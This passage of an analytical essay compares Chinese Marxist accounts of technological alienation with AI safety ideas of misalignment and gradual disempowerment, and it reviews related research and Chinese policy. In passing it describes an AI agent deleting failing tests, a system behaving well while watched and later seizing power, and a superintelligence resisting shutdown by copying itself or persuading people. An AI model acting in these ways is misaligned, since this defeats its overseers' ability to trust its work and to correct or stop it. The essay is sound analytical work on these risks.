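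Liu Yanhong criticizes the field of AI law and doesn't discuss alienation by name. But her complaint about loose concepts also applies to some uses of *yihua*, such as Zhang Haiyan's in the article on copyright enforcement. Tian's argument meets Liu's standard better, because he extends the old doctrine of subordination to a new kind of workplace. Part of Liu's case is less convincing now, because she assumed that machines able to choose and act for themselves were too remote to need any law.

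Sun and Wen also recommend education. Sun wants consumers to understand digital products and resist the pressure to buy, and Wen wants the public to recognise how algorithms steer them. This could help someone who wants to spend less time watching videos, but it would do little for a delivery rider who already understands the rating system and still needs the next order.

Wen draws a cultural remedy from the Chinese classics. The *Book of Changes* distinguishes the Way (道) from the vessel or tool (器), and Confucius said that a gentleman is not a vessel, which Wen takes to mean that people should not limit themselves to a single function. Wang Qian and Zhang Wei, in *从科学文化看人工智能发展的“可能”与“应当”*, likewise want the Way to govern technique. They also propose assessments before decisions and reviews at later stages, which would give the principle some practical effect.

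Some philosophical remedies ask people to change themselves. Liu Guixiang (2022), in *历史唯物主义视阈中数字资本的异化及其扬弃*, argues that neither rejecting digital technology nor giving up human subjectivity will work, and that people and technology must shape each other until a "new subject" emerges. Sun Wei (2025), in *人工智能时代的技术异化及其矫治*, turns to Kant and Heidegger to recover the "free spirit" in philosophy. Sun argues that technology has joined with the logic of capital to rule people, and that it now reaches into their private lives and habits of thought. Philosophy might help people notice that their thinking has changed, but if capital is part of the cause, as Sun argues, this would not change who controls the technology.

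## How does alienation differ from misalignment and gradual disempowerment?

Most Chinese critics of technological alienation want to change who controls AI, while English-language work on AI safety more often starts from the worry that nobody will control it. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its designers or users did not intend. For example, if a programmer tells an AI agent to make software pass its tests, the agent might delete the tests it fails. In the most feared case, a very capable system behaves well while people are watching and later takes power to pursue an unintended goal.

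The nearest Chinese term is loss of control (失控). *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing on AI. It proposes that AI is out of control if it fails to follow the objectives people intended, which is misalignment, or if people can't effectively oversee it and intervene.

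Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue cite evidence that alignment is fragile. In a 2025 experiment, researchers from Truthful AI, University College London and other institutions further trained seemingly well-aligned models on computer code, and the models then behaved badly on many other subjects.

### A dispatch system that obeys

Suppose a food-delivery company tells its dispatch system to cut delivery times without raising pay. The system estimates from riders' past trips how fast they can go, shortens the time it allows them, and sends fewer orders to those who arrive late. It does what the managers asked, and they can switch it off whenever they like, so it is aligned with the company. But it uses the riders' own effort to set tighter deadlines for them, which is alienation in the strict sense.

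Changing platforms may not help ride-hailing drivers. Chen (2026), in *AI 时代的数智治理*, an article on governing AI, repeats the French economist Cédric Durand's argument that the platforms all work in much the same way, so a driver who switches only moves from one feudal estate to another.

The agent that deleted the tests, by contrast, was misaligned but did not cause alienation. It broke its instructions, but once the programmer restores the tests, nobody's work has come under an alien power. A single system could do both kinds of harm, for instance if the dispatch software began setting deadlines that the company had forbidden.

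A safety researcher might object that riders are human too, so a system that wears them out isn't aligned. Some definitions of alignment allow this objection. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) uses "alignment" for the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. This definition doesn't specify whose wishes count when the riders want more time and the company wants them to take less. Marxists begin with that conflict. Techniques that only make the system follow the company's instructions more closely could leave the riders worse off.

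### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why these institutions serve people as well as they do. The first is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second, which they think matters more, is that institutions can't run without human work and thought. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and workers have received about 60 percent of GDP for over a century. People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work to supply it, and because the buyers earn money from their own work.

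AI could remove this need for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved to other work, but AI may come to do nearly all mental work better than people. Companies that kept people in charge would then lose business to companies that didn't. AI is also cheap to copy, and few of the taxes and safety rules that apply to human workers apply to it. As wages shrank, people would have less say in what the economy produced. They might stay comfortable while most economic activity served purposes that had nothing to do with them. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy.

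Culture has depended on people too. Ideas that ruin the communities that adopt them have tended to disappear with those communities. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, even a deeply harmful ideology might survive without human followers.

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and soldiers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and can therefore be less responsive to their citizens. A state that relied on automated security forces and taxes from AI companies would need its people even less.

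These institutions may not correct each other. If AI took people's jobs, for example, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

Gradual loss of control does not require any AI to seek power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as unintentional and the result of many agents, with no single defining event. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions could drift away from human interests even if every AI system followed its instructions, so aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough.

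The evidence for this argument is uneven. Rentier states show that a government can become less accountable when it needs its citizens' money less, though those governments still need human soldiers and officials. For culture, the main example is "Sydney", an erratic personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Posts and news stories about it entered the training data of later models, some of which now imitate it after a few lines of prompting. But people did much of the spreading, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that the harm was small.

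Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument treats technology as the main force in history and leaves out conflict. In the scenario, each change makes the next one worse, and nobody seriously resists. Jedlička expects people to react to what they think AI will do, perhaps long before it can do it, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank. Shanghai's instruction against the "strictest algorithm" is a small example of such resistance. Kulveit and colleagues do propose limits on AI, including mandatory human oversight, but they expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because countries and companies would gain an advantage by dropping them. Neither paper measures how strong that competitive pressure is.

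### The three framings compared

| Question | Alienation | Misalignment | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the harm? | People's own product or activity rules them | An AI system pursues a goal nobody intended, and at worst takes control | People lose influence over the economy, culture and the state |
| Who or what dominates? | The technology's owners or, on some accounts, the technology itself | The AI system | Institutions that no longer need people, and the AI systems running them |
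| Does the AI need goals of its own? | No | Yes, at least in the sense of pursuing an unintended goal | No |
| Would a fully obedient AI be safe? | No, because it may obey someone with power over others | Yes as regards this danger, though people could still misuse it | No |
| What is the remedy? | New ownership, legal limits on algorithms, or education | Better training, testing and human oversight | Protecting human influence, international coordination and aligning whole institutions |
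| What would count against the claim? | People who work under or rely on AI keep real control over their work and judgement | Very capable systems keep to their intended goals, even when nobody is watching | Institutions keep serving people after they stop needing human work |

Researchers cannot yet test decisively for gradual disempowerment, but they can look for early signs. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much widely read or watched material people still create. These measures would not show whether a delivery rider has any control over her day.

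### Where alienation and gradual disempowerment part

Marxists and Kulveit's group agree that something people built can come to rule them while working exactly as designed. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in an AI-run economy to cattle on an industrial farm, fed by systems the animals neither understand nor influence. Sun Weiping similarly describes people as "vassals" of an intelligent system. Kulveit and colleagues also cite an argument that corporations already harm human welfare where the law is weak and shareholders benefit.

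The accounts of alienation and gradual disempowerment disagree about what work does for people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people are safer because employers and governments need them. Marx argued that capital dominated workers because it needed their labour. Both can be right, since workers whom an employer needs can go on strike and still have no control over an ordinary working day. Full automation would end the wage labour that Marx thought alienating, but it would also end workers' power to strike.

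The victims differ as well. Marx wrote about workers ruled by other people, whereas Kulveit and colleagues write mostly about humanity as a whole and consider whether power may pass from people to AI systems. Even owners might lose power. The paper cites England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

The deepest difference is that alienation rests on Marx's idea of human nature, while gradual disempowerment is about human influence. A woman could live on a generous state income, have a real say in how her country is run, and spend her days watching whatever an algorithm chooses. She would still have influence, but a Marxist could say she had lost the free and conscious activity that makes her human. Her cousin might happily build furniture all day in a country where AI systems make every important decision.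 He would have the activity Marx valued but no influence over his society.

This affects the remedies. Many of the Chinese Marxists want public ownership of AI or data, but a state that owned the AI and lived off its output would need its citizens less. Marx wrote of ownership by the associated workers, which might avoid the problem if the workers could really direct the system and replace the people running it. A Marxist could reply that Kulveit and colleagues take competition between companies for granted, when a society could change the ownership that drives it. Changing ownership would still leave competition between states.

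### Looking for disempowerment in conversations

Researchers have started to measure something close to the alienation of thought. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and two of their co-authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

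They count people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Someone's true values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these harms. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95 percent of the second model's ratings were within one level of human ratings.

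Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted values or actions was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software. The researchers also found signs that beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048 percent of conversations, and actions in 0.018 percent. Some users had sent messages that the AI wrote for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

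A few users called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, which closely resembles the slavery Sun Weiping describes. But unlike Marx's workers, who avoided their work when they could, users rated conversations with more potential for disempowerment above average. That response is more like Wang Yaqi's description of people sinking into a responsive system.

The rates are low, but they can't be used to tell whether AI weakens judgement over time, because the researchers rated each conversation separately. The researchers would also have missed anyone who regretted following the AI's advice but never came back to say so. In a separate set of conversations that users had given feedback on, moderate or severe potential seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the kinds of people giving feedback may have changed.

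The definition also leaves out part of what Chinese critics fear. Sharma and colleagues don't count losing a skill as disempowerment unless people need that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. On this view, someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost nothing that matters. A critic who values human abilities for their own sake would disagree.

### Chinese and Western authors on both sides

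Many authors don't fit a division in which Chinese writers worry about alienation and Western writers about alignment. Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue accept the aim of aligning AI with human values but criticise how developers pursue it. They argue that developers wrongly treat people as the only subjects, treat technology as neutral, and try to control systems whose decisions they can't explain. They fear the result will be a "reverse value alignment", in which people adopt the values of AI.

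Reverse alignment begins with deception. An AI system imitates good behaviour in training, or a company markets a poorly tested product as ethical, and people stop being careful. People then gradually surrender their authority over values, for example by phrasing their questions and even their thoughts to suit the machine. In the final stage, reverse colonisation, whatever a computer can calculate takes priority and everything else becomes marginal. Sun and Wang call this "AI fetishism" (AI 拜物教) and a form of alienation, and they stress that it could happen without the AI starting it.

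Their account begins with something close to misalignment and ends with something close to gradual disempowerment. They support it mainly with philosophy. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations in which users had actually made value judgements that weren't their own and found none, although this would be hard to see in a single conversation.

Sun and Wang propose treating humans and AI as two subjects, at least in theory, and giving AI systems limited lifespans, abilities and computing power. The limits would address the danger more directly than treating AI as an equal, which might encourage the deference Sun and Wang want to prevent.

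Chen, a professor at Fudan University, discusses alienation alongside a dispute in Silicon Valley between "effective accelerationists", who want to develop AI as fast as possible, and supporters of "superalignment". Superalignment means ensuring, before anyone builds AI far more capable than humans, that it will share human values. Chen favours caution and wants to protect people's subjectivity, but also blames accelerationism for the power of digital platforms, which is older than that movement.

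Chen takes much of this criticism of platforms from Western left-wing authors, including Durand and the former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis, who calls ordinary social media users "cloud serfs". Other Western authors apply Marx to AI more directly. In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff consider whether capitalism could eventually do without human workers. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) applies a theory of work that Harry Braverman developed from Marx in the 1970s to the study of computing. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) traces Marx's concept of the "general intellect", which Wang Yaqi also uses, through the Italian philosopher Antonio Negri to recent work on platforms.

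Some Chinese scholars write about extreme risks without relying on the idea of alienation. Weng Chunlu (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, warns of an AI "Chernobyl" and proposes safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. Yang Qingfeng (2025), in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, considers how a superintelligence might respond to an attempt to shut it down, for instance by copying itself or talking people out of it. Sun Xiaoxia (2026), in *中國人工智能立法*, thinks "risk anxiety" should not dominate Chinese law. In Sun's view, many problems arise because AI systems can do more than they understand, so the law should match a system's abilities to the task.

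China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the country's internet regulator released in September 2025, covers all of these concerns to some extent. Its drafters don't rule out that AI could suddenly become much more intelligent, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humanity for control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the framework recommends that humans keep the final decision and that developers build in "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. The drafters also warn that labour is losing value as a factor of production and that reliance on AI could erode independent learning and creativity.

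The framework isn't binding. Sheehan and Singer expect parts of it to become technical standards, but they note that the main purpose of China's binding AI rules so far has been to control politically sensitive content.
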